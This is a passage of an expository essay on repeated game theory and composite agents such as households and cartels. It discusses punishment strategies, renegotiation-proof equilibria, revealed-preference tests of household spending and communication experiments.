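−(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ) + 2δᵀ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0, which means δᵀ ≥ 1/3.

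The second part will accept one month of unreturned favors only if its discount factor is at least 1/3. Twelve months require 0.913, and ten years require 0.991. At 0.9, it will accept ten months but not eleven. A more generous reward afterwards helps only a little, because a part can never average more than 2.67 while the other gets at least 0. Even with that maximum reward, no agreement at 0.9 can include thirteen months of unreturned favors in a row. The theorem therefore permits any finite behavior at some level of patience, but not at every level. Wolitzky (2024) raises a similar issue about folk theorems in general in the lecture *Topics in Repeated Games*. These theorems hold the game and the players' information fixed while patience grows, so they don't show how all three jointly determine the prospects for cooperation.

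The theorem also does not make every strategy an equilibrium. A well-known example is tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other part's last move. If both parts follow it and one defects once, they take turns defecting forever. In the running game, the part that is supposed to retaliate would do better to ignore the defection if δ is above 1/3, and the threat of retaliation is too weak to prevent the defection if δ is below 1/3. Tit-for-tat is therefore subgame-perfect only when δ is exactly 1/3.

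### Two households with identical parts

The choice of punishment can affect a composite agent's behavior more than the aims of its parts do. Suppose two households have members who all have the payoffs of the running game and a discount factor of 0.9. Both households have agreed to cooperate every month. In the forgiving household, after any defection, both spouses defect for one month and then cooperate again. In the unforgiving household, both spouses defect forever after any defection.

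Both agreements are subgame-perfect. In the forgiving household, a spouse who defects gains 1 now and loses 2 next month, so cooperation requires 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. In the unforgiving household it requires δ ≥ 1/3, as before.

Now suppose that in 2% of the months in which the spouses mean to cooperate, one of them forgets a favor and the other notices. This raises the two thresholds only slightly, to about 0.52 and 0.34. The spouses may know that it was an accident, but they punish it anyway, because excusing forgetfulness would give both of them a reason to forget.

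If a punishment lasts *k* months and slips occur in a share *p* of cooperative months, the household spends *kp*/(1 + *kp*) of its time in punishment in the long run. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) derives the formula for cartels from which this follows. With *p* = 0.02, the share is about 2% for a one-month punishment and 19% for a one-year punishment. It approaches 100% as the punishment gets longer.

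| | Forgiving household | Unforgiving household |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agreement calls for cooperation after 1 year | 98% | 78% |
| The same after 10 years | 98% | 9% |
| Share of time in punishment in the long run | 2% | 100% |
| Long-run average payoff per spouse | 1.94 | 0 |

Someone who knew everything about the spouses' aims and patience, but not their agreement, could not predict whether they would be cooperating in ten years. The folk theorem doesn't determine which agreement they will have, so the agreement must depend on something else, such as how they learned to deal with each other.

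No fixed utility function over joint actions fits either household both before and after a slip, just as none fits the couple in the two Marches. The function would have to rate mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally, so it wouldn't predict which one the household will choose.

Changing the Pareto weights can't explain a switch to mutual defection. Mutual cooperation gives each spouse a utility of 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, so any weighted sum of their utilities is higher under cooperation, unless both weights are zero. Punishment therefore differs from the shifts in bargaining power that Theloudis and colleagues studied. Such a shift can explain why a couple starts to favor the wife over the husband, but not why it starts to choose something worse for both.

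A utility function of the augmented state does work, and each household needs to remember only one fact. The forgiving household remembers whether someone slipped last month while the couple was cooperating, and the unforgiving household remembers whether anyone has ever slipped. If we ignore the small chance of future slips, a slip lowers each spouse's promised payoff from 20 to 18 in the forgiving household and to 0 in the unforgiving one. The two households therefore have different utility functions, even though the spouses in them have the same ones.

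### If nobody ever slips

A defender of the single-agent view can fairly reply that the households in the example punish only because of slips. Game theorists distinguish behavior on the equilibrium path, which is what happens if every part follows its strategy, from behavior off the path, which is what the strategies prescribe after a deviation. Without slips, the two households differ only off the path. Both cooperate every month, and an outsider with fifty years of records could model either one as a person who maximizes the equally weighted sum of the spouses' utilities, without ever making a wrong prediction.

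The reply is correct for these two households, but it assumes that the agreed path is steady. When the husband returns his wife's favor every second month, both keep their agreement, yet their joint action changes every month. Both joint actions maximize a weighted sum of their utilities only if his weight is exactly three times hers, and even then the sum doesn't explain why they alternate. Rasmusen's theorem allows far more irregular paths on which no one deviates, so the whole looks steady only if the parts have agreed on a steady path.

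The single-agent description can still fail as soon as something unforeseen happens. A forgotten favor, a lost message or a new spouse who doesn't know the rules can start a feud in a household where the description predicts cooperation. *Test-then-Punish* (2026), which extends folk theorems to players who can't observe each other perfectly, deliberately uses a definition of equilibrium that requires players to respond almost optimally only after histories that are likely to arise. That is reasonable for predicting an ordinary month, but less reassuring for predicting how a composite agent will behave after an accident.

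Accidental punishments may also be a normal part of the agreement. Green and Porter argued that punishments never occur in earlier models only because those models assume certainty. In their own model, the members of a cartel can't see each other's output, so they watch the market price. A low price could mean that someone has cheated or that demand has fallen. Whenever the price drops below an agreed level, all the firms produce more for a fixed time, which looks like a price war. No firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this, but they raise output anyway because cheating would be profitable if they didn't. In a numerical example close to estimates for an American railroad cartel, a ten-week price war breaks out about once a year, so punishment takes up about a fifth of the time on the equilibrium path.

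Cartels are a useful test because their members want different things and generally can't take each other to court. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 on the Joint Executive Committee, a railroad cartel. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand alone, without switches between cooperation and competition, explained its prices and quantities. Ellison (1994) reexamined the same cartel in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* and found some support for Green and Porter's theory. But prices alone are weak evidence, because a cartel that keeps collapsing and re-forming can produce much the same pattern as one that carries out planned punishments.

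*Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* (Levenstein, 1996) draws on surviving letters and agreements, as well as prices, from a cartel that sold the chemical bromine between 1885 and 1914. The letters show that explicit threats of price wars were crucial to the firms' decisions to cooperate. But Levenstein attributes only two of the six price wars, which lasted 12 and 6 weeks, mainly to the difficulty of monitoring other firms. The other four lasted from 21 to 201 weeks and were mainly fights over how to divide the profits. The records therefore give more support to the idea that threats hold such groups together than to the idea that most of the visible fighting is punishment. As the firms gained experience, they collected more information about one another and found other ways to punish, and price wars became rarer, although the threat of them remained.

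## How options nobody chooses change what the whole chooses

In the running game, two parts cooperate every month because each threatens to defect permanently if the other defects, and neither ever carries out the threat. Suppose the second part signs an irrevocable standing order to do its favor every month, so it can no longer defect. The first part can then defect every month without being punished and collect 3 instead of 2. The second part's payoff falls from 2 to −1 because it lost an option it was never going to use.

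Removing an option also removes the threat of using it. A single agent with a fixed ranking would not change its choice after losing an option it wasn't going to use, but the two parts do. After the standing order, they could still both cooperate but no longer do, which violates Sen's contraction condition.

### A game played twice

Behavior can also change when both parts lose the same option. Debraj Ray (2006), in lecture notes titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives an example with three actions:

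| | Second part plays A | Second part plays B | Second part plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First part plays A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **First part plays B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First part plays C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two partners will sell their shop after two more seasons. Playing A means working for the shop, B means diverting its customers to a private business, and C means running half of the shop separately. If both play C, each earns a little, but if only one does, neither earns anything.

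In the last season there is no future to protect, so the partners have to play an equilibrium of the single game. If they don't randomize, there are two, both playing B for 3 each and both playing C for 1 each. They can therefore agree to play A in the first season, then B if both have kept to this and C if not. A partner who complies gets 4 + 3δ. One who plays B in the first season gets 5 + δ. Complying is at least as good when 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. (If they can randomize, a third equilibrium gives each of them only 0.75 in the last season. As a threat it is harsher than C, and it lowers the threshold to 4/9.)

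Cooperation in the running game would unravel if the parts knew which month was the last, because the game has only one equilibrium when played once. The partners avoid this because their last season has both good and bad equilibria for them.

Now suppose the landlord adds a lease clause that forbids splitting the shop, which removes C. B then gives each partner more than A, whatever the other does, so both will play B in the last season regardless of what happened before. Nothing therefore deters them from playing B in the first season, and they play B twice. With a discount factor of 0.9, each gets 5.7 instead of 6.7.

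When C is available, the whole plays A and then B. Without C, it plays B in both seasons, even though it could still play A and then B. No ranking of the possible two-season plans produces both choices, so this breaks the contraction condition. Each partner would also pay the landlord up to 1 to leave the clause out and keep C available, though neither expects to use it. A single agent that knew what it would do would pay nothing for this.

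The example assumes that the partners settle on the equilibrium that is best for both. Playing B twice is an equilibrium even when C is available, so the new clause would not change the behavior of partners who were already doing that. The example also assumes that they would play C after a deviation, even though both would by then prefer B. Debraj Ray wrote the example to raise this second problem.

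### Actions, outcomes and strategies

The landlord's clause removes an action, C, from the partners' menu. They therefore lose a way of responding to each other as well as an outcome they would never have reached. When the city's hotels are full, by contrast, a couple loses only a final outcome, the holiday.

A defender of the single-agent view can use this to defend the contraction condition, by arguing that each partner really chose the strategy "play A, then B if we both played A and C if we didn't". Removing C made that strategy unavailable, so the whole did not abandon an option it still had. The reply is correct, but it has the same drawback as adding promised payoffs to the augmented state. An outsider can see A and B, and can perhaps read the lease, but can't see what the partners would have done after a deviation that never happened.

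If the parts play a game only once and choose simultaneously, deleting actions that nobody uses only removes ways to deviate, so the old equilibrium survives, although the parts might still move to another one. Deleting an unused action can upset an equilibrium only if that action was a possible response to an earlier move.

Even then, the unused option may be redundant. Suppose the running game has a third action, "wreck", which gives both parts −1 for the month if either takes it. The parts can now threaten to answer any defection by wrecking every month from then on. Each has reason to carry out the threat, because it gets −1 anyway if the other wrecks. Cooperating is worth 2/(1 − δ), while defecting once and then being punished is worth 3 − δ/(1 − δ), so the minimum discount factor for cooperation falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Removing "wreck" would end cooperation between two parts with a discount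 factor of 0.3, but two parts with a discount factor of 0.9 could still cooperate, because the threat of permanent defection is enough to deter them from defecting.

### Any pattern of choice fits some game

Threats are one way a group can make choices that fit no ranking. Bossert and Sprumont (2013) show in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable* that groups can produce every possible pattern of choices. In their model, members move one after another, each seeing all earlier moves, until they reach an outcome. Every member has a strict ranking of the outcomes. Backward induction solves such a game by working out what the last mover would choose, then moving back one step at a time. If an outcome becomes unavailable, one cuts off the branches that lead to it and solves what remains.

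Each game therefore generates a choice function, a rule that picks one outcome from every possible menu. Bossert and Sprumont proved the converse, that every choice function on a finite set of outcomes comes from some game of this kind.

With three outcomes there are 24 choice functions, of which only 6 follow a ranking. The strangest of the others pick from the full menu the very option that they reject in every pair. Bossert and Sprumont draw a game with five decision points that does this. Two people are enough to fill all five, and they can have exactly opposite tastes. Suppose a wife ranks the sea first, then the city, then the mountains, and her husband ranks the mountains first, then the city, then the sea. The wife begins by choosing one of two procedures:

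- *He picks.* The husband chooses between the sea and the mountains.
- *He books or passes.* The husband books the sea or the city himself, or he lets his wife choose between the sea and the mountains.

| Places with free rooms | Result if he picks | Result if he books or passes | Where the couple goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, mountains | Mountains | Sea | Sea |
| Sea, city | Sea | City | Sea |
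| Mountains, city | Mountains | Mountains | Mountains |
| All three | Mountains | City | City |

The couple chooses both the sea and the mountains over the city, yet it goes to the city when all three places have rooms. With everything open, the wife avoids the first procedure because it would send them to the mountains, his favorite, and the husband books the city because she would otherwise take him to the sea, her favorite. When the mountains are full, she can safely let him pick, and they end up at the sea. When the sea is full, he can safely pass, and they end up in the mountains. An option the couple doesn't choose can therefore change its choice just by being available, and neither spouse has to remember or punish anything.

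The general proof combines small games into larger ones. Bossert and Sprumont start with any ranking and count the menus on which the group departs from it. They first build a game for the case of a single exception. If there are more, they pick two of the exceptional menus and take two games that match the group's choices everywhere, except that one follows the ranking on the first menu and the other follows it on the second. They then add a new person at the top who decides which game the group will play. On all other menus both games lead to the same outcome, so this person's preferences don't matter. On each of the two selected menus, one game leads to the group's actual choice and the other to the top-ranked option. They show that a single ranking can make the new person prefer the actual choice on both menus.

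This construction can require an enormous committee, since the game may double in size with every exception, and ten outcomes allow 1,013 menus with at least two options. It is more useful for showing the limits of what an outsider can infer than for describing real groups. Someone who sees only menus and results, without knowing who decides what, can never rule out that a group is made of rational members reasoning correctly about one another.

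### Tests that a group can fail

In the theorem, the outsider doesn't know who the members are, what order they move in, or how often the same outcome appears in the game. If the outsider learns any of these, it becomes possible for a group to fail.

Bossert and Sprumont report that Xu and Zhou (2007) studied the same question for games in which each outcome appears at exactly one endpoint, and that this restriction makes some choice functions impossible. The couple's holiday choices are one example. In the game above, the sea appears three times and the mountains twice. If each place appeared only once, the city could win from the full menu only if someone chose it over another place. With only those two places on the menu, that person would face the same choice and pick the city again, so the city could not lose to every other place in pairwise choices.

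Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, go further and suppose that the outsider knows the whole game except for the players' preferences, and can watch what happens as various endings become unavailable. (This is the economist Indrajit Ray, not Debraj Ray.) They prove that the results fit a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if they meet three conditions:

1. No player's choices between pairs of endings run in a circle.
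2. If play passes through some point in the game, then starting from that point leads to the same ending.
3. Whoever decides at a given point prefers the ending that follows to the one that any rejected branch would have led to. The outsider checks this by offering just those two endings.

In one of their examples, relabeled here, an owner can keep or cut her staff's bonus. If she cuts it, the staff either accept the cut or strike. The table compares a firm that meets all three conditions with one that doesn't.

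| Endings available | Result in the first firm | Result in the second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cut and accept, cut and strike | Strike | Accept |
| Keep, cut and strike | Keep | Keep |
| Keep, cut and accept | Cut and accept | Cut and accept |
| All three | Keep | Keep |

In the first firm, the owner would most like to cut her staff's bonus and have them accept it, and would least like a strike. The staff would strike if she cut the bonus, so she keeps it. If the law banned strikes, she would cut it, even though nobody had been striking. The firm's choices between pairs of outcomes form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them, but the owner's choices and the staff's choices are each consistent.

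The second firm breaks the third condition. Its staff would accept a cut, and the owner prefers an accepted cut to keeping the bonus, yet she keeps it when all three endings are available. Ray and Snyder (2003), in *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games*, analyze the same pattern and show that it still fits a weaker notion of equilibrium, in which the owner gives in to a strike threat that the staff would not carry out. Their tests can therefore distinguish a credible threat from an empty one and identify the player and the moment at which credibility fails.

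However, the distinction is reliable only if the outsider knows what game is being played. If the owner and staff expect to negotiate again next year, a strike that costs the staff money now could earn them more later. The owner of the second firm might then be right to fear a strike, and the outsider would be wrong to treat one round of negotiation as the whole game. Nishimura (2021), in *Revealed Preferences of Individual Players in Sequential Games*, extends the tests to games without a last move and to a single player whose partners may be irrational, but also stresses that an outsider who doesn't observe the structure of the game cannot refute any of these theories.

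Sprumont's *On the testable implications of collective choice theories* (2000) identifies which patterns of joint action fit an equilibrium when the parts act at the same moment and the outsider can watch them with different sets of actions. One of its conditions, a counterpart of Sen's, is that a pair of actions the parts choose must remain a choice after they lose other actions. The standing order at the start of this section leads the parts to violate this condition. Both cooperate when both are free to defect, but the first defects when the second no longer can, so something beyond the payoffs of a single month must have been restraining it.

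Inference in the other direction is harder. Sprumont also proved that if two agents always settle on a single pair of actions, any behavior that fits self-interested equilibrium also fits efficient cooperation between agents with some other preferences. An outsider who sees two parts defect every month could therefore explain their behavior as efficient cooperation by assuming that both prefer mutual defection. However, some efficient behavior does not fit self-interested equilibrium under any preferences.

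An outsider may also see the choices of only one part, such as a wife whose husband declines to be studied. Hara and Prado (2023), in *Choice against Phantoms*, ask what her choices would reveal if she were playing an equilibrium against hidden opponents. If the opponents' options can change whenever hers do, any pattern of choices is possible. If a hidden opponent's options stay fixed, the contraction condition is the only testable restriction on her choices. In that case, if she always picks exactly one option and the outsider has seen her choose from every menu of up to three options, her choices look like those of someone maximizing her own utility function.

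### What household spending reveals

Household surveys record what people bought, what it cost and how much they spent in total, but not what couples would choose from every possible menu. Economists therefore rely on changes in prices and budgets to test whether a couple acts as if it had a single utility function. They often compare couples with people who live alone. If a test rejects a single utility function for couples but not for singles, the rejection probably comes from having two decision makers rather than from a flaw in the test.

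Browning and Chiappori (1998) made this comparison in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, using a series of Canadian spending surveys. They relied on a property that every utility maximizer's purchases must have. Suppose the price of wine rises slightly and the buyer gets just enough extra income to be no worse off. The change in her bread purchases, per dollar of price increase, must equal the change in her wine purchases if the price of bread rose instead and she were compensated in the same way. In a couple, a price change can also shift the Pareto weights, which breaks the equality. But if the two spouses bargain efficiently, every departure from the equality must come through their one relative weight, so only certain patterns of departure are possible.

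The data rejected the equality for couples but not for singles. The couples' departures from it were compatible with the pattern efficient bargaining allows. Later work on American households found the same contrast between singles and couples in how spending changes over time.

These are good grounds for denying that the average couple acts like one person with fixed aims, but they are much weaker evidence about how the spouses reach their decisions. The Canadian surveys questioned different households each time, so they can't show whether a couple's purchases depend on what one spouse did last year. A failure to reject efficiency is also weak evidence unless the test would have detected inefficient couples, and economists have rarely checked whether it would. A feud over housework, for example, might not affect what a couple buys. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, adds that Browning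 and Chiappori's test assumes a particular form for the demand equations and can reject a correct theory if that form is wrong.

Revealed-preference tests avoid such equations. *Consume Now or Later?* (Adams, Cherchye and colleagues, 2014) used a panel that followed the same Spanish households over time to test whether any utility function with a constant discount rate could have led to each household's purchases. The method turns the theory into inequalities and checks whether any numbers satisfy them all. If none do, no utility function of the usual shape could have produced those purchases. The paper heavily rejected a single time-consistent utility function for couples, but the same model did significantly better for people living alone.

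They then gave each spouse a separate utility function and discount rate. Limited differences in patience between spouses were enough to explain the behavior of 97.2% of the households. On this evidence, a household can drop its plans even when both spouses are individually consistent, which fits Jackson and Yariv's theorem about groups with unequal patience.

The figure is weaker as evidence of bargaining. A model with two discount rates can fit everything that a model with one can, and more, so its success rate was bound to rise. The method finds the smallest difference in patience that would make a couple's purchases fit, not the actual difference. Older couples needed a smaller one, which Adams and colleagues take as a sign that they are better matched. Unequal patience can also reverse a couple's plans without any quarrel or renegotiation, so a good fit doesn't show that either took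 place. Conversely, a couple with different discount rates will look like a single consistent agent if the more patient spouse loses power at exactly the right rate, although Adams and colleagues consider this a theoretical curiosity.

Hubner's own result makes comparisons with singles harder to interpret. Many economists assume that people in couples have the same kinds of preferences as people who live alone, and use singles to work out what each spouse wants. Hubner tests this assumption by first imagining a married couple, Zeus and Hera, and two singles, Apollo and Athena. Because nobody can observe what Zeus alone prefers, Hubner asks whether the couple's purchases would still make sense as a joint decision if Zeus had Apollo's preferences and Hera had Athena's. If not, at least one spouse's preferences differ from those of the matching single. Hubner then asks whether whole populations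 contain enough singles of each type to account for the couples. The answer was consistently no in Dutch, Russian and Spanish panels, the last from the same survey that Adams and colleagues used.

This doesn't overturn the earlier findings. Married people could have unusual tastes and still act as one agent, provided those tastes were fixed, so a difference in tastes doesn't by itself explain why couples fail. But it does make singles an imperfect control group. A model of individual behavior that fits people living alone might fit husbands and wives less often, even if one could observe each spouse separately.

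Economists can also test for a lack of cooperation. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2010) derived conditions for households in which the spouses don't cooperate, and applied them to Russian data. These conditions don't imply the ones for cooperative households, or vice versa, so a household's purchases can fit both theories, one of them or neither. If they fit both, the purchases alone don't show whether the couple cooperates.

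None of these studies covers a couple losing an option that it wasn't using. The obvious candidate is divorce, which in Theloudis and colleagues' model affects how spouses share their income even if neither leaves. A direct test would be to follow couples who stayed together through a change in the law that made divorce easier or harder, and check whether their spending or working hours changed. A change would show only that the option of leaving matters. Showing that the spouses were using it as a punishment would also require some record of what they had done to each other.

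## Whether the parts will call off costly punishments

A wife and husband play the running game with a discount factor of 0.9 and have agreed to defect forever after any defection. One month the husband defects. Carrying out the threat would leave each of them with 0 from then on instead of 20. Neither can restore cooperation alone, but they live together and can talk, and both gain if they agree to call off the punishment.

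But if the husband foresees this, the threat no longer deters him. Defecting gives him 3 this month and 18 from the cooperation that resumes next month, or 21 in total, compared with 20 for keeping the agreement. The forgiving household's milder threat, one month of mutual defection, has the same problem, because both spouses would gain by skipping the punishment.

The partners who will sell their shop after two more seasons are in the same position, because splitting the shop after a deviation would hurt them both. Debraj Ray points out that if they can talk between the seasons, they will probably agree not to split it, and then nothing deters them from deviating in the first season. They lose exactly as much from being able to talk as they did from the landlord's clause.

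Punishments that hurt everyone are also the main reason no Pareto weights describe a feuding household. If the parts would call off such punishments, the whole might behave more like a single agent.

### A punishment that the victim wants

Farrell and Maskin looked for agreements that survive this kind of conversation. An equilibrium contains a plan for every possible history, including one where nobody has ever defected and one where the husband defected last month. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of these plans is worse for both parts than another of them. Otherwise, two parts in the worse plan could switch to the better one, which they already accept as workable. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently arrived at the same definition in 1989 and called it internal consistency.

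Permanent defection fails this test, because both parts do worse with 0 each than with 20 each. But a punishment can pass if it hurts the offender and benefits the victim. In the running game, the parts can use a one-month penance. A part that defects must cooperate the next month while the other defects, and then both cooperate again. If the offender refuses, it owes the same penance the following month.

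The offender gains 1 by defecting (3 instead of 2) and loses 3 a month later (−1 instead of 2). Defecting therefore doesn't pay if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3. The offender must also be willing to do the penance. Refusing gives it 0 now instead of −1 but postpones the return to cooperation by a month, and this isn't worthwhile if −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0, which again means δ ≥ 1/3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals from the start of the month are:

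| | Offender | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Forgive and cooperate at once | 20 | 20 |
| One month of penance, then cooperate | 17 | 21 |

The offender wants to be forgiven, but the victim would lose 1 by agreeing, so talking doesn't undermine the threat. The parts also don't need to be more patient than they would under a threat of permanent defection, which also needs a discount factor of 1/3. Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with emphasizing this, and they consider it unusual. In the running game, the victim gets 3 while the offender can get no more than 0, and few games allow a punishment so good for one side and so bad for the other.

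Their general condition is about whether such punishments exist. Two sufficiently patient parts can sustain a pair of average payoffs in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if, for each part, there is a pair of actions with two properties:

- The offender gets less than its agreed average, even if it responds as well as it can to the other's action.
- The other part gets at least its agreed average.

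The condition is also necessary, except that the offender's payoff may sometimes equal its agreed average. (The proof needed a correction, which appeared in 2019, but the penance in the running game can be checked directly, as above.)

The weak test rules out wasteful threats, but it still allows wasteful behavior to continue indefinitely. In the running game, every pair of average payoffs that the folk theorem allows also meets Farrell and Maskin's condition. Even two parts that defect every month, whatever happened before, pass the test because they have only one plan and so nothing better to switch to.

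Farrell and Maskin therefore added a stricter requirement. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if none of its plans is worse for both parts than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Constant defection fails because both parts would prefer cooperation backed by penance. If the parts in the running game are patient enough, only efficient average payoffs pass, meaning neither part could get more without the other getting less. The penance agreement passes because its payoffs are efficient after every history.

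The strict test rejects an equilibrium if the parts would prefer one that passes the weak test, even though passing the weak test doesn't make an alternative credible. Farrell and Maskin concede that the strict test may be too demanding for this reason, and in some games no equilibrium passes it. They are also unsure that either test makes sense for three or more parts, because two of them could renegotiate without the third.

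### Where forgiveness helps and where it hurts

Talking can remove waste completely. In the earlier example, two parts draw lots every month and sabotage each other a quarter of the time, although both would rather help. One part can punish the other only by sabotaging, which hurts the saboteur more than the victim. Every punishment therefore leaves the punisher worse off than the agreement to sabotage on schedule does, so that agreement fails even the weak test. Only helping every month passes, and a single agent who wants both parts to do well would do the same.

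Farrell and Maskin's modified version of stone-scissors-paper has the opposite result. The winner of each round gets 1, and a loss or a tie gives 0. If both players choose at random, each wins a third of the time and so averages 1/3. Patient players who couldn't renegotiate could enforce an agreement to take turns winning, which would give them an average of 1/2 each. If they can renegotiate, neither can average more than 1/3, however patient they are.

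This is because a punisher can never do better than the player it is punishing. Suppose the punisher's most likely choice is stone, with probability 1/2. The offender can then win half the time by always choosing paper. The punisher can't win more often than that, because only one of its options beats any given choice by the offender, and it plays no option with probability above 1/2. By Farrell and Maskin's condition, neither player can then average more than the other after any history. All plans must therefore be equally good for both players, so neither can threaten the other with a worse one.

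This example is fragile, because slightly changing the payoffs of stone-scissors-paper is enough to restore an efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test. Evans and Maskin (1989) proved in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has such an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Their theorem covers only the players' average payoffs under the agreement, so the punishments that enforce it may still be wasteful.

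More often, renegotiation limits how unequal an agreement can be. In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two firms without production costs each decide how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. Under the folk theorem, a patient cartel can divide the monopoly profit in any proportion, as long as each firm gets something. If the firms can renegotiate, each needs more than 1/9 of the profit. To punish a firm that gets less, its rival would have to flood the market, which would earn the rival less than its agreed share of more than 8/9, so it would rather forgive. If the punishments must also be efficient, each firm needs more than 1/4. If the firms set prices instead of quantities, each needs about 0.32 even when inefficient punishments are allowed.

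Renegotiation can also make cooperation break down at regular intervals. Debraj Ray gives the example of a lender and a borrower who deal with each other for a known number of periods. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and a borrower who defaults pays a fixed penalty of 110. In the last period, the lender can safely lend 100, because the borrower owes 110, which is no more than the penalty. The lender also chooses which of two projects the loan finances. Project A earns the borrower 22 more per 100 borrowed than project B, but the lender gets the same interest from both.

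One period earlier, the lender can threaten to insist on project B next time if the borrower defaults. The borrower would lose 22, so the lender can now lend 120, on which the borrower owes 132. The lender would not agree to drop the threat in a renegotiation, because it would gain nothing by doing so. But if project B can use no more than 110, switching to it from a loan of 120 would mean a smaller loan, which is worse for both sides, so they would never carry out the threat. In the period before a loan of 120, the lender can therefore lend only 100. In the period before that, the threat is credible again, so over six periods the loans are 120, 100, 120, 100, 120 and 100.

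Nobody defaults in this example, and only the number of periods left changes. The pair still fails the same-choice test unless that number counts as part of the situation. Similarly, Bernheim and Ray found that in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma without a last period, only cyclical behavior passed their own stricter test at certain intermediate discount factors.

### Why the parts might not forgive

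All of this assumes that the parts move to a better plan whenever they can both see one. But real negotiations often fail, at least for a while, and strikes and lockouts are expensive for both sides. Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, therefore model the bargaining explicitly. In each period, the players negotiate, and can pay each other, before they choose their actions. If they fail to agree, neither pays the other, and they may act wastefully until they next negotiate. The model assumes that how they act doesn't depend on how the negotiation failed.

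Under these assumptions, all equilibria give the players the same total payoff. Good agreements generally require bad behavior after a disagreement, because the prospect of it gives the victim something to bargain with. The players always reach a deal, so an outsider never sees this behavior. Miller and Watson's earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, applies the model to a prisoner's dilemma like the running game. If the second player has cheated and negotiation then fails, the plan is for the second player to cooperate while the first defects. Both know this would be wasteful, so they agree that the offender pays the first player and both cooperate immediately.

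Bargaining softens the punishment because the offender shares in what the deal saves. In the running game with equal bargaining power, the model implies that an offender can always negotiate an average of at least 1 a month, compared with 0 under permanent defection. A part that defects then averages 3(1 − δ) + δ, which is no more than the 2 from cooperating if δ ≥ 1/2. Two parts with a discount factor of 0.4 could cooperate with the help of penance, but not if the offender could bargain over it this way.

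The right model depends on what a conversation can change, and theorists disagree about that. In *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (2023), Miller and Watson argue that earlier models of informal contracts gave bargaining no real role. Details that should matter, such as who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, had no effect on the possible equilibrium payoffs, so the predictions depended on which equilibrium the theorist chose.

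Others doubt that the parts can simply replace an old agreement with a new one. Farrell and Maskin describe models by Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim in which the original agreement stays in force and either player can insist on returning to it. In Asheim's version, the victim could pretend to forgive, defect while the offender cooperates, and then invoke the original agreement. The agreement wouldn't penalize the victim, because both players had failed to carry out the punishment. An offender who foresees this may prefer the original punishment, even though it is worse for both players than a sincere fresh start.

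Distrust can have a similar effect. Rabin's *Reneging and Renegotiation* assumes that someone who cheats early in a game will find it hard to get others to believe later promises. A husband who has just broken an agreement may sincerely propose to start again, but if his wife expects him to defect, she will defect too. The couple then can't switch to the better plan, so the threat of a feud becomes credible again. Rabin shows that this assumption allows much more cooperation in some games than Farrell and Maskin's approach does. In other games it rules out efficient equilibria, even for players who are almost perfectly patient.

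### Experiments with a second conversation

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested whether a chance to forgive destroys cooperation. They had 346 students play a two-period pricing game for money. In each period, two players chose a low, medium or high price. These were the most important payoffs:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
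| Both choose high | 60 each | 120 each |
| Both choose medium | 45 each | 90 each |
| Both choose low | 15 each | 30 each |
| One chooses medium, the other high | 114 and −24 | 96 and 4 |

Undercutting a partner in the first period raises a player's payoff by 54, from 60 to 114. Only the threat of a low price in the second period can deter this, because it lowers the cheater's payoff by 90, whereas a medium price lowers it by only 30. But once the second period arrives, both players would rather have 120 than 30. If they can talk between the periods, theory therefore predicts that they will forgive any cheating and that nobody will choose the high price at the start.

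Each student played 20 rounds, with a new partner every time. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth only 4% chose the high price in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then let groups communicate in different ways. In the group that could chat freely before the first period, cooperation was common at first, declined until round 17 and then recovered, with 72% choosing the high price in round 20. The group that could also chat between the periods cooperated even more, without any decline, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

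The students did forgive, as the theory predicts. When one player had cheated, somebody proposed the high price for the second period in 89% of the conversations, and 64% of these pairs then both chose it. Among the victims, 65% chose the high price, compared with 45% in the group that could chat only at the beginning. By rounds 15 and 16, breaking an agreement in the forgiving group raised a player's earnings by 35 on average, yet few players did it.

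Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that the second conversation gave victims another way to punish. Of the cheated players, 73% scolded the other player, often rudely. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Scolding costs the victim nothing, so the victim has no reason to call it off.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Of the 76 students in the group, 56 were never scolded, and they broke only 2% of their agreements. They may have feared a scolding, but they could just as well have been honest. The other 20 broke 49% of their agreements, and 52% after their first scolding, so scolding didn't deter the students who received it.

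A follow-up experiment supports the explanation somewhat better. When the players could only pick messages from a menu without insults, a second round of messages neither raised nor lowered cooperation. Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible communication and cooperation*, also ran a two-stage experiment with limited messages. They found, as the theory predicts, that messages before the game increased cooperation, but much less if the players could also send messages between the stages. In the earlier version in Wengström's thesis, *Communication in Games and Decision Making under Risk* (2007), messages before the game had a significant effect only when the players couldn't communicate again.

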